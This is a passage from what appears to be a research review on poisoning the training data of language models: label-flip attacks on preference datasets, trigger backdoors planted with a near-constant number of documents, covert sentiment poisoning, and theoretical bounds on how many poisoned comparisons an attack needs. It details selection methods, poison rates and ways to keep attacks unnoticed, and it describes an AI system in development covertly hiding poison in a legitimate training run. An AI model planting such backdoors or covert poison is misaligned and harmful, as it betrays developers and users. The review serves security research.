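An attacker can make a model's answers more expensive by making them longer, because commercial models usually charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, used label flips alone to lengthen answers. They poisoned the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which has about 330,000 comparisons, and trained LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from early 2023, with PPO. The SFT step used a separate, clean dataset, so the poison could reach the language model only through the reward model.

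RankPoison chooses which labels to flip in three steps. It first keeps only comparisons in which the preferred answer is the shorter one, since flipping these rewards length. It then discards comparisons whose two answers a clean reward model scores very differently for safety, because flipping those would damage the trained model's harmlessness and make the attack easier to notice. It caps the remaining pool at a quarter of the dataset. Finally, it flips the comparisons in this pool with the largest difference in length until it reaches the chosen poison rate.

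At 5%, or about 16,500 flips, the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. The poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's on 73.1% of prompts, compared with about half for two equally trained models. Flipping the same number of labels at random, among comparisons whose preferred answer was shorter, lengthened the average answer to 74 tokens and made 57.1% of answers longer than the clean model's. Random flipping also raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, while RankPoison raised it to only 9.9%.

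The clean reward model scored the longer of two test answers higher 42% of the time, and the poisoned one did so 50% of the time. The flips had only removed an existing preference for brevity, but that was enough to make answers a third longer after PPO. Rando and Tramèr's 0.5% backdoor also removed a preference without reversing it, but it had no effect after PPO. A well-trained model can write a longer refusal at any time but seldom writes a harmful answer.

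Wang and colleagues tested poison rates of 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%. At 1%, or about 3,300 flips, neither RankPoison nor random flipping made answers longer. They conclude that the attack needs at least 3%, or about 9,900 flips, though they tested no rate between 1% and 3%. Above 5%, RankPoison became less effective because the safety filter left too few examples to choose from.

The filter limits the attack's effect. Without it, poisoning 5% of the data raised the average answer length to 116 tokens and the share of harmful answers to 16.7%. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed gives up about half of that extra length.

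Other results suggest that length may be hard to steer. Flipping the same 5% of labels toward answers with more exclamation marks raised the rate at which they appeared in the model's responses from 1.7% to 76.3%. That is a much larger effect than a third more tokens, although the researchers reported no results for exclamation marks at lower poisoning rates. They also tried a loose trigger, flipping only comparisons whose question contained the word "How". Answers to such questions were longer than the clean model's 70% of the time, but so were 54% of answers to other questions, so the behavior spread slightly to questions without the trigger.

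RankPoison assumes an attacker who can read the whole dataset before choosing which labels to flip, but a real annotator sees only the comparisons they are given. Seventy annotators produced the 330,000 comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF, so each handled about 1.4% of them on average. Two annotators could in principle reach about 3%, but only by flipping every comparison they were given, useful or not, and the random-flip results show how much that would weaken the attack.

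### Choosing which labels to flip

The gap between random and selected flips recurs across this research and is the main reason some published budgets are tiny. The smallest comes from an overlapping team, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), who asked in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* how many flips it takes to promote one chosen answer above the others in a dataset. They picked the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest, and called the attack fully successful when the poisoned reward model scored that answer above every other answer in the data.

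On a 30,000-comparison version of PKU-SafeRLHF, this took 0.3% of the labels, or about 90 flips. The method ranks comparisons by how closely the losing answer resembles the target and flips the closest ones. It works so well here because the dataset has relatively few distinct prompts and answers and many near-copies of each. Flipping the labels on the copies makes the model favor the target too. As described earlier, false labels take effect only if they outnumber honest ones on comparisons that the model treats as alike. Here that group can be small enough for 90 flips to be a majority.

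The effect survived reinforcement learning. The resulting language model chose a randomly picked target answer 93% of the time when 1% of the labels were false and 99% of the time when 5% were, compared with less than 1% when the labels were clean. The researchers ran the language-model experiment only once, because of its cost, and did not report results for it with less than 1% false labels, so the 0.3% figure applies only to the reward model.

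The rate also depends on the domain. When the researchers attacked reward models for simulated robots, Atari games and product recommendations, poisoning 1% of the labels promoted a chosen product 60–70% of the time, and poisoning 5% did so every time. On two of the three robot tasks, the attack succeeded only just over 50% of the time with 10% of the labels poisoned. Making a model give one particular reply to a prompt is also a much narrower goal than changing a habit, and is closer to planting a single fact than to making the model mention a brand wherever it can.

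*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern with a different goal. The researchers flipped labels to make a reward model worse at judging safety while leaving its judgment of ordinary chat intact. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to find 32 features linked to safety. They then flipped the comparisons in which the preferred answer showed these features most strongly. The dataset had about 102,000 comparisons, and the reward models were the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

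The safety score is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model ranks the safer answer first. With 0.5% of labels flipped, or about 510, the 1-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 92.3 to 83.1. At 5% it fell to 71.8. The chat score changed little, from 89.4 to 91.3. Random flips at the same rates barely changed the safety score, which was 92.8 with 5% flipped. A cruder method, which flipped the comparisons with the largest difference in reward, lowered the safety score to 77.7 at 5% but also lowered the chat score to 57.5.

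Shi and colleagues tested only reward models, and even after their 5% attack, the reward model ranked the safer answer first in 72% of comparisons. Rando and Tramèr's reward models, with 5% of a smaller dataset poisoned, did so only 28% of the time when the trigger was present. Weakening safety generally, without a trigger, therefore seems to take more poisoned data than planting a trigger, at least in the reward model. Like the other selective methods, Shi and colleagues' attack also requires an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset and train models on it.

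### Steering by votes

An attacker who can only vote on responses has the least power, because the model writes the text. To get around this, Hillel and colleagues prompt the model to choose at random between a true and a false statement, then give a thumbs-up when it produces the false one. Two small models complied in 47% and 68% of cases. This partly overcomes an obstacle that protects PPO, which can reinforce an answer only after the model has written it.

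In the main test, 200 poisoned items in a dataset of 2,000 taught the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr about an imaginary animal called a wag. Asked to choose between a statement that wags exist and one that they do not, the clean model picked the false one 5% of the time. After the attack it did so 51% of the time, or 65% when the attacker added the question itself to the prompt. Random guessing would give 50%, so the attack mostly erased the model's preference for the true statement. When the researchers skipped the voting and put the false answers directly into the training data, still at 200 of 2,000 items, the model picked the false statement 97% of the time.

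They then varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data, using fake financial news. The clean model agreed with the false headline 34% of the time, and 10% poisoning raised this to about 81%. With 100 poisoned items among 10,000 clean ones, or about 1%, the model still agreed 73% of the time. They attribute this to the number of poisoned items and argue that ordinary feedback on other subjects does little to oppose a false headline.

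On open questions, though, where the model had to describe a wag in its own words, it still described it as it had before the attack, even when 2,000 of 5,000 items were poisoned. With 5,000 of 10,000 items poisoned, it gave the false description 16% of the time. The attacker's control over the text made far more difference than the number of votes. When the attacker had written false answers directly into the data, 200 of them had been enough to reach 93%.

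Insecure code was the exception. The votes trained the model to leave out a security check when its code contacts a website, and 200 votes were enough for the flaw to appear in 60% of open-ended programming answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than planting an unfamiliar idea. The code that models learn from often leaves out that check, but nothing in their training describes a wag.

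The experiment had a weaker effect with DPO than its summary implies. The researchers call the effects of DPO and KTO comparable, but on the two-option test they report 11% for DPO, against 51% and 65% for KTO.

Another recent experiment with DPO also suggests that a modest share of poison is not always enough. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers took two models already fine-tuned on Anthropic's data and trained them further with DPO, poisoning 10% of the comparisons. In the poisoned comparisons, the preferred answer took a negative view of AI, and the rejected one gave similar information without it. The models learned to prefer the planted stance in nearly all of these comparisons. On new prompts, they expressed it more often than before, but still not very often. The researchers attribute this to the way DPO compares the two answers' probabilities, which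 lets a model satisfy a comparison by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the preferred one something it would write unprompted. Best-of-N trains directly on the chosen answers, which may be why Baumgärtner and colleagues had much more success with a lower poisoning rate.

### Rates and counts side by side

The case that steering takes little poisoned data is strongest on SHP. An outsider who can only add comparisons to a public dataset needs to supply 1% of it. The added text closely resembles the clean text, the usual accuracy check does not reveal it, and the finished model can praise the chosen name in almost every answer. The reward-model runs suggest that a somewhat smaller share might be enough for praise. The main qualification is that 5.1% of the SFT examples were also poisoned, so a developer who used other data for SFT would have faced a different attack.

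Length does not fit the case at all, as the counts show.

| Planted behavior | Dataset | Poison rate | Poison count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal backdoor (Rando and Tramèr) | Harmless-base | 4% | 1,700 | No effect |
| Universal backdoor (Rando and Tramèr) | Harmless-base | 5% | 2,130 | Worked |
| Name in a chosen tone (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | Helpful-base | 4.6% | 2,000 | 10 of 12 worked |
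| Name in a chosen tone (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | SHP | 1% | 3,500 | 8 of 12 worked |
| Longer answers (Wang and colleagues) | PKU-SafeRLHF | 1% | 3,300 | No effect |
| Longer answers (Wang and colleagues) | PKU-SafeRLHF | 3% | 9,900 | Worked |
| Longer answers (Wang and colleagues) | Anthropic harmlessness data | 5% | about 2,100 | Worked |

Making answers longer took a poisoning rate of 3% to 5%, about the same as a universal backdoor. In PKU-SafeRLHF that meant flipping 9,900 to 16,500 labels, five to eight times as many as the backdoor needed. SHP is nearly the same size as PKU-SafeRLHF, but roughly 3,500 poisoned comparisons were enough in SHP to plant a name, while 3,300 in PKU-SafeRLHF failed to lengthen answers. Several differences could account for this. Wang and colleagues flipped existing labels and left the SFT data clean, while Baumgärtner and colleagues wrote new text and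 poisoned the SFT data too. Honest comparisons also give the model evidence about length in almost every case and almost none about Coca Cola.

The last row is Wang and colleagues' check on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data. With RankPoison, the average answer grew from 42 to 55 tokens and 69% of answers were longer than the clean model's, similar to the results on the larger dataset. Random flips had no effect. About 2,100 flips therefore succeeded in a dataset of 42,500 comparisons, while 3,300 had failed in one of 330,000, so the number of poisoned comparisons alone cannot determine the outcome for this behavior.

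## The case that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough

The experiments on comparisons leave it unclear how dataset size affects poisoning. Rando and Tramèr kept it fixed, and the teams led by Baumgärtner and Wang changed it only by switching to a different dataset. Researchers studying other stages of training have run a cleaner test, keeping the number of poisoned items fixed and adding clean data to see whether the attack weakens. In the largest such test, the attack did not weaken. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents in models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

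If comparisons behaved the same way, the 5% figure for universal backdoors would be misleading. The 2,130 flipped comparisons behind it would work in a dataset of any size, and in a dataset of a million they would make up only 0.2%.

### 250 documents in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the public web, where an attacker can also publish.

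Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest saw about 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in this text and ran every combination three times.

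The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document was ordinary text followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers would have been harder to measure, because a model that has not yet had safety training continues harmful text even without the trigger.

To detect gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives the $T$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the perplexity is

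$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Big)$$

Each model continued 300 test passages with the trigger and without it. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text had visibly broken down. A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

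With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The larger models in these runs also trained on more clean data, so two effects could have canceled out. More clean text might dilute the poison, while a larger model might learn more from each poisoned document. The researchers therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about as well across this fourfold range. The two effects could still cancel out over the full twentyfold range, but that would not protect a developer who always trains larger models on more data.

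Souly and colleagues then tried a subtler behavior, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint saved midway through its training. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. However, the model needed more poisoned samples when they were packed densely into the same training batches. They suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and dense packing spreads the same samples over fewer updates.

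### A hundred times more clean data in fine-tuning

The same team's supervised fine-tuning experiments are closer to preference training because they start from a finished chat model and use thousands of curated items instead of billions of tokens. The main experiment also plants the behavior that Rando and Tramèr studied, answering harmful requests when a trigger is present.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from 2024, on a mixture of three kinds of examples:

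- ordinary requests with helpful answers;
- harmful requests with refusals;
- harmful requests that contain the trigger, with harmful answers (the poison).

The researchers varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and tried a range of poison counts for each amount, with five runs per setting. A language model judged whether the finished models complied with new harmful requests. It also judged their responses to requests without the trigger and requests with a similar but wrong phrase, because a backdoor that the wrong phrase also triggers is easier to discover.

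The hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference to the attack success rate. In one run, 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 led the model to comply with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It still refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with the wrong phrase.

However, the hundredfold increase in clean data came from ordinary requests. The researchers always included as many refusals as poisoned examples, so the ratio of clean to poisoned examples among harmful requests stayed at one to one. Harmless-base, the data behind the 5% figure, consists of conversations about harmful requests, and at a 5% poison rate it has 19 clean comparisons for every poisoned one. The Llama experiment therefore does not show what happens when clean examples of the same kind outnumber the poisoned ones.

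In another experiment, the researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when a question contained the trigger. All the clean examples were questions with English answers, so the added data directly resembled the poison. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is between 5% and 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. To limit costs, the researchers ran most settings at the largest size only once.

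They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama did, but the number was again about the same however much clean data they used. They could not determine why it needed more, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

The researchers call the required number "near-constant" because it did rise slightly with dataset size. They searched for the simplest formula that fitted the results. For Llama, with $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, it was

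$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, while a larger dataset only raises the base. To keep the success rate the same as $n$ grows, $k$ has to grow in proportion to $\log \log n$, which increases extremely slowly. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. If the poisoned share had to stay at 3%, the larger dataset would need 3,000.

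The shape of the curve is more trustworthy than its constants. The corresponding formula for GPT-3.5-turbo's German backdoor implies 32 to 37 examples, but the runs needed 50 to 90. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas would fit the same data and that small changes to the data could produce a different formula.

### Poison order and learning rate

These results hold when the poison is spread evenly through training. In further runs with Llama, the researchers put all the harmful requests, poisoned and clean, at the beginning or end of training. Poison at the beginning took effect, but training on 100,000 ordinary examples afterward reduced the success rate almost to zero.

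Poisoned examples at the end of training worked well if there were at least 100 of them. Twenty were too few, although 20 at the beginning planted a backdoor that the ordinary examples after them did not completely remove. Fewer were needed at the end after 1,000 ordinary examples than after 10,000, so the amount of clean data did matter in this arrangement. The researchers have no good explanation, but suspect that fine-tuning on ordinary examples makes the backdoor harder for the model to learn. This matters for preference data because developers often collect comparisons in rounds, and an annotator who joins for one round might poison only one stretch of training.

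The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, changed the number of poisoned examples needed more than dataset size did. With 1,000 training examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate, but 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. When the learning rate declined steadily toward zero, as it does in many training runs, poisoned examples at the end of training had little effect.

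A backdoor also has to survive later training. The researchers further fine-tuned two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had the German backdoor, using German questions with English answers and no trigger. Between 50 and 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and 100 cut its success rate to below 30%. A similar treatment almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. The few hundred documents that plant a backdoor in pretraining may therefore be too few to affect a finished chatbot.

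### An earlier sign and later repeats

Earlier research had also reported successful attacks with small numbers of poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make models classify any text containing "James Bond" as positive. The models were based on Google's T5 and had 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The training data contained about 500 examples from each of ten classification datasets, plus between 20 and 400 poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative test texts that mentioned the name, on tasks it had not seen in training.

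Those 100 examples were about 2% of the training data. Wan and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so their result fits a fixed share as well as a fixed number. Other results show how much else the budget depends on:

- When the poisoned examples had to carry correct labels, 100 of them produced only 55.6% misclassification and 400 produced 77.6%.
- When the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth, the 92.8% fell to 29.9%.
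- In a separate attack meant to ruin the model's answers on any task, 756 poisoned examples did almost nothing when they came from two tasks, but caused large errors when they came from 36.

When applying a fixed count to a universal backdoor, the spread of examples across tasks matters because the backdoor also has to work on topics absent from the poisoned data. A few hundred examples on one subject may not have the same effect as a few hundred spread across many.

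Since 2025, other teams have repeated the test of a fixed count in supervised fine-tuning, on smaller scales:

- Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, planted a backdoor that makes Llama models go along with harmful requests, using poisoned answers that contained no harmful text.
- *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes poison that makes a model reveal passages from its fine-tuning data.
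- Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained an agent to take a hidden extra action when a condition was met, and varied the poisoned and clean data separately over 161 runs.

The table sets their results beside those of Souly and colleagues.

| Experiment | Planted behavior | Clean or total data | Poison count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 250 worked, 100 failed |
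| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Switch to German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 |
| Tan and colleagues | Going along with harmful requests | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | about 50 |
| *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* | Revealing training data | 2,500 to 10,000 examples | 100 had a similar effect throughout |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden action by an agent | 795 to 3,181 examples | about 1,000, none below 750 |

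The number of poisoned examples required barely changed within each row as the dataset grew, but it varied about twentyfold between fine-tuned behaviors. The agent experiment needed at least 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. So a fixed number, where one exists, has to be measured for each behavior and training method. The 250-document figure is no guide to how many comparisons would plant a universal backdoor or a brand name.

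### Experiments in which a fixed count did not decide

The main counter-evidence comes from *Insider Training*, a 2025 preprint by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues at LASR Labs, a research programme in London. They tried to change a model's sentiment without a trigger, under conditions a real attacker might face. The attacker is an employee, or an AI system used in development, who has to hide the poison in a training run with a legitimate purpose. Here the legitimate purpose was to make Google's Gemma-3-12B answer more concisely, and the hidden aim was to make it express fondness for the United Kingdom or for turkeys.

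The supervised fine-tuning experiments used 10,000 examples. A copy of the model, instructed to love the target, wrote the poisoned answers, and a filter removed every open reference to the target. An attack counted as successful if the trained model named the target as its favorite in 20% of answers, or preferred it to an alternative in 40% of two-way choices. Success required a poison rate of about 75%, or 7,500 examples.

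Another experiment used reinforcement learning on 500 prompts, with a corrupted grader that rewarded praise of the target. Poisoning 25% of the prompts, or 125, was enough to plant the behavior. But the attacker also controlled the reward, so the prompt count understates the attacker's influence.

The researchers varied the poison rate but kept the dataset size fixed, so the share and the number of poisoned examples rose together, and the study cannot show which one mattered. It does show that a few hundred examples are not enough for some goals, especially when each example shows the behavior only faintly.

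In their next study, *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) separated the number of poisoned examples from their share of the training set. They used similar filtered answers to make Gemma-3 favor Catholicism, and varied the poisoned share in training sets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, which had the same poisoned share but twice as many poisoned examples. In a companion post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, they write that this "complicates" the earlier finding that the absolute number of poisoned examples determines whether an attack works.

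The comparison covers one target and only a twofold change in size, far less than the hundredfold range that Souly and colleagues tested. The outcome also depended on the type of prompt, not only on the share of poisoned examples. With all 5,000 examples poisoned, the model named Catholicism in more than half of its test answers if the poisoned examples used open-ended prompts, such as a request for a story, but in fewer than 20% if the prompts left less room for choice.

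The absence of a trigger may explain the conflict. One reader replied to the post that clean examples counteract a change in the model's general behavior, but not a response to a rare phrase they never contain. Draganov and colleagues also planted a version with a trigger, but they used only one mixture, of 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, so they did not test this explanation.

Even with a trigger, clean data can change the outcome. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model to use only German, then had it write lists of numbers. The lists contained no German words, and each of the 5,000 prompts included the name Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or none, the fine-tuned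 model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

Extra training steps did not account for this, because training for as long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the clean lists that the name was what set the poisoned ones apart. This result goes beyond the claim that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, since adding clean data made the poison more effective. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In another experiment, 600 poisoned examples among 20,000 clean ones gave Gemma-3-4b-it a 19th-century persona in 77.3% of triggered answers, while 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same size did so in 7.7%.

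When measuring how many poisoned examples an attack needs, testing them alone or at a very high rate can make them look weaker than they would be mixed into a large clean dataset.

### From example answers to comparisons

All the evidence for a constant number of poisoned examples comes from models trained to reproduce text, either documents or example answers. Nobody appears to have published the same test for DPO or a reward model, with a fixed set of poisoned comparisons and a clean dataset that grows tenfold or more. Souly and colleagues limited their post-training attacks to supervised fine-tuning, and they note that earlier work on poisoned preferences did not examine how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Newer work often has the same gap. For example, the DPO experiment in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tests only one amount of poisoned data, 13,680 pairs,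 or about 5% of the dataset.

The closest thing to a test of this claim is Hillel and colleagues' experiment on fake financial headlines, in which 100 poisoned items remained effective among 10,000 clean ones. But those items were single votes for KTO, and the aim was to plant particular claims without a trigger. Wang and colleagues' results on answer length are evidence against a fixed number, because an attack with more flipped labels failed in their larger dataset.

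Poisoned comparisons probably behave differently from poisoned example answers, especially when training uses a separate reward model. A poisoned example answer contains the text that the attacker wants the model to write, and the model trains on it directly. A flipped comparison only relabels existing answers, and with PPO it affects the language model only through the reward model's scores. A fixed number of poisoned comparisons might therefore reliably corrupt the reward model in a dataset of any size and still leave the language model unchanged, as in Rando and Tramèr's main runs with poisoning rates below 5%.

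A constant count is more plausible for DPO, because the language model trains directly on the attacker's preferred answer, and a rare trigger would not appear in the honest comparisons, just as it did not appear in Souly and colleagues' clean examples. But DPO also trains on a rejected answer, which supervised fine-tuning does not have. So even if DPO needs a constant number of poisoned comparisons, the 50 to 90 examples that changed GPT-3.5-turbo's language are weak evidence of what that number would be.

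## Is it the number or the share of poisoned comparisons that matters?

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents at every corpus size they tested, but the attack on answer length needed more flipped labels in a larger dataset. No experiment has settled the question for comparisons, so the best guide is mathematical analysis of how simplified preference models respond to poison. Several teams have done this analysis, and most of their bounds grow in proportion to the amount of clean data. That proportionality depends on an assumption about what the clean data contain, which doesn't hold when the attack uses a trigger.

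### How many comparisons an attacker has to add

Nika and colleagues study an attacker who adds comparisons to a clean dataset of $\bar n$ comparisons. To make the problem solvable, they represent each answer by a fixed list of numbers, its features, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them with weights $\omega$. If $d$ stands for the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, training the reward model means minimizing

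$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}} -\log\sigma(\omega\cdot d)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\omega\rVert^2$$

The sum includes both clean and poisoned comparisons. The last term is a regularization penalty that pulls the weights toward zero, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

For single answers, their bound for a pipeline with a separate reward model becomes

$$\hat n_{\text{RLHF}} \;\le\; \left\lceil \frac{1}{\xi_{\max}}\Big(\lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2 + 2\,\bar n\,\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert\Big)\right\rceil$$

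Here $\omega^\dagger$ is a set of reward weights under which the attacker's target model is the best possible one. The two terms in brackets measure what resists the attacker:

- The penalty contributes $\lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2$, which does not depend on the size of the dataset.
- The clean comparisons contribute at most $2\bar n\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert$. Each feature vector has a length of at most 1, so $d$ has a length of at most 2, and no comparison can pull harder than that.

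One added comparison can contribute at most $\xi_{\max}$, about 0.28, toward overcoming this resistance. Its contribution is its gap $x$ times the strength of its pull, or $x/(1+e^x)$, which is largest when the gap is about 1.3 points.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $\omega^\dagger$ has a length of 2. With 40,000 clean comparisons, the bound is about 575,000 added comparisons, of which the penalty accounts for about 14. With 400,000 clean comparisons, the bound is about 5.75 million. With no clean data, 15 added comparisons would be enough.

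Fourteen times as much data as the developer supplies is an upper bound on what the attacker needs, and it assumes that every clean comparison works against the target as strongly as possible. An attacker who had to supply that much would not be much of a threat, but the attacker may need less, and needs none if the clean data already lead to the target.

The DPO bound has a similar form. If the attacker has to hit the target almost exactly, it is approximately

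$$\hat n_{\text{DPO}} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\beta\bar n+\lambda}{\xi_{\max}}\;\lVert\bar\theta-\theta^\dagger\rVert\,\big(3\lVert\theta^\dagger\rVert+\lVert\theta_\mu\rVert\big)$$

Here $\theta^\dagger$ is the parameter vector of the target model, $\bar\theta$ the one that clean training would produce, and $\theta_\mu$ the one before preference training. The number of poisoned comparisons again grows with the amount of clean data, and also with the distance between $\theta^\dagger$ and $\bar\theta$.

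For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound, a number below which the attack must fail. Apart from rounding, it is

$$\hat n_{\text{DPO}} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{\xi_{\max}}\Big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2-\bar n$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the tolerated error. The size of the clean dataset appears with a minus sign, as if every clean comparison might be helping the attacker. With 40,000 clean comparisons and the modest values used above, the right-hand side is far below zero, so the bound rules nothing out. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites this work as showing that an attacker needs a number of added pairs that scales with the dataset. The theorems show only that such a number is enough.

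The same weakness limits their comparison of the two training methods. They conclude that the farther the target is from the starting model, the better DPO resists poisoning compared with a pipeline that uses a reward model. Because this conclusion relies on the lower bound, they note that it is meaningful only if the target is very far away or the clean dataset is small.

Stronger evidence that the share matters comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of actions and rewards instead of comparisons. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove that an attacker who can alter a fraction $\epsilon$ of the record can cause a loss of performance proportional to $\epsilon$ times the number of features, whatever the learning method. This is a worst-case result, in which the attacker alters the most damaging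 entries.

### How many labels an attacker has to flip

For label flips, the theory does give a minimum. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* considers DPO on a model in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features, with weights $\theta$, plus a normalizing constant. The loss on one comparison is $-\log\sigma(z)$, with $z=\beta(\theta\cdot d-b)$. Here $d$ is the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and $b$ measures how strongly the starting model already favored the preferred answer.

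The slope of this loss with respect to $\theta$ gives the direction and strength of the comparison's pull. Before and after a flip, it is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta\,\sigma(z)\,d$$

The difference is $\beta d$. The terms containing $\sigma(z)$ cancel, so a flip shifts the total slope by the same vector whatever the model has learned so far. (This is the general form of the 0.12 and 0.88 that added up to 1 in the basil example.)

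Training stops where the total slope is zero. Let $g^\dagger$ be the slope of the clean loss at the attacker's target $\theta^\dagger$. For training to end there, the flips have to cancel it exactly:

$$g^\dagger+\sum_{i\in\text{flips}}\beta\,d_i=0$$

Each $d_i$ has a length of at most 2, so each flip can cancel a length of at most $2\beta$. The number of flips must therefore satisfy

$$\text{flips}\;\ge\;\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

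If the attacker can tolerate a remaining slope of length $\varepsilon$, the top of the fraction becomes $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon$.

The dataset's size affects the minimum number of flips through $g^\dagger$, which is a sum over all clean comparisons. Suppose the average clean slope at the target has a length of 0.02 per comparison and $\beta$ is 0.1. In a dataset of 40,000 comparisons, $g^\dagger$ has a length of 800, and the attacker needs at least $800/0.2 = 4{,}000$ flips. In a dataset of 400,000, the length is 8,000 and the minimum is 40,000 flips. Both minimums are 10% of the data because the average clean slope is a tenth of 0.2, the steepest slope that any single comparison can have in this set-up.

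If the penalty is small, a small $\beta$ protects the developer less than the formula seems to imply. The researchers note that a smaller $\beta$ reduces the effect of each flip, but the clean comparisons' slopes contain the same factor $\beta$, so most of the effect cancels. What remains comes from the way $\beta$ changes $z$.

They also prove a condition under which no attack with $K$ flips can succeed. It compares $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$ with $\sqrt K$ times a measure of how closely the comparisons' feature differences align. As a dataset grows with similar comparisons, that measure grows with the square root of the dataset's size, while $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$ grows in proportion to the size. The condition therefore again rules out attacks that flip up to a fixed share of the comparisons.

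Several assumptions stand behind the 10%:

- The features are fixed, whereas a real language model changes its internal features as it trains.
- Training runs until it reaches the exact minimum of the loss.
- The loss is a sum over comparisons, and the larger dataset contains more of the same kind of data.
- The attacker wants one particular set of parameters, not just any model that shows some behavior.
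- Some set of existing comparisons, once flipped, really does lead to the target. Deciding whether one exists is computationally hard in general.

The experiments cannot test the scaling. On subsets of SHP with 50 and 401 comparisons, the researchers chose 7 or 10 labels to flip, computed the model that would result, and ran their algorithms to find a set of flips that leads to it. In the 50-comparison test, both algorithms recovered the seven flips exactly, and the flips moved the trained model away from the clean one. But the target needed seven flips because the researchers had built it from seven flips, so these results don't show how many flips an attacker would need to plant a behavior they wanted.

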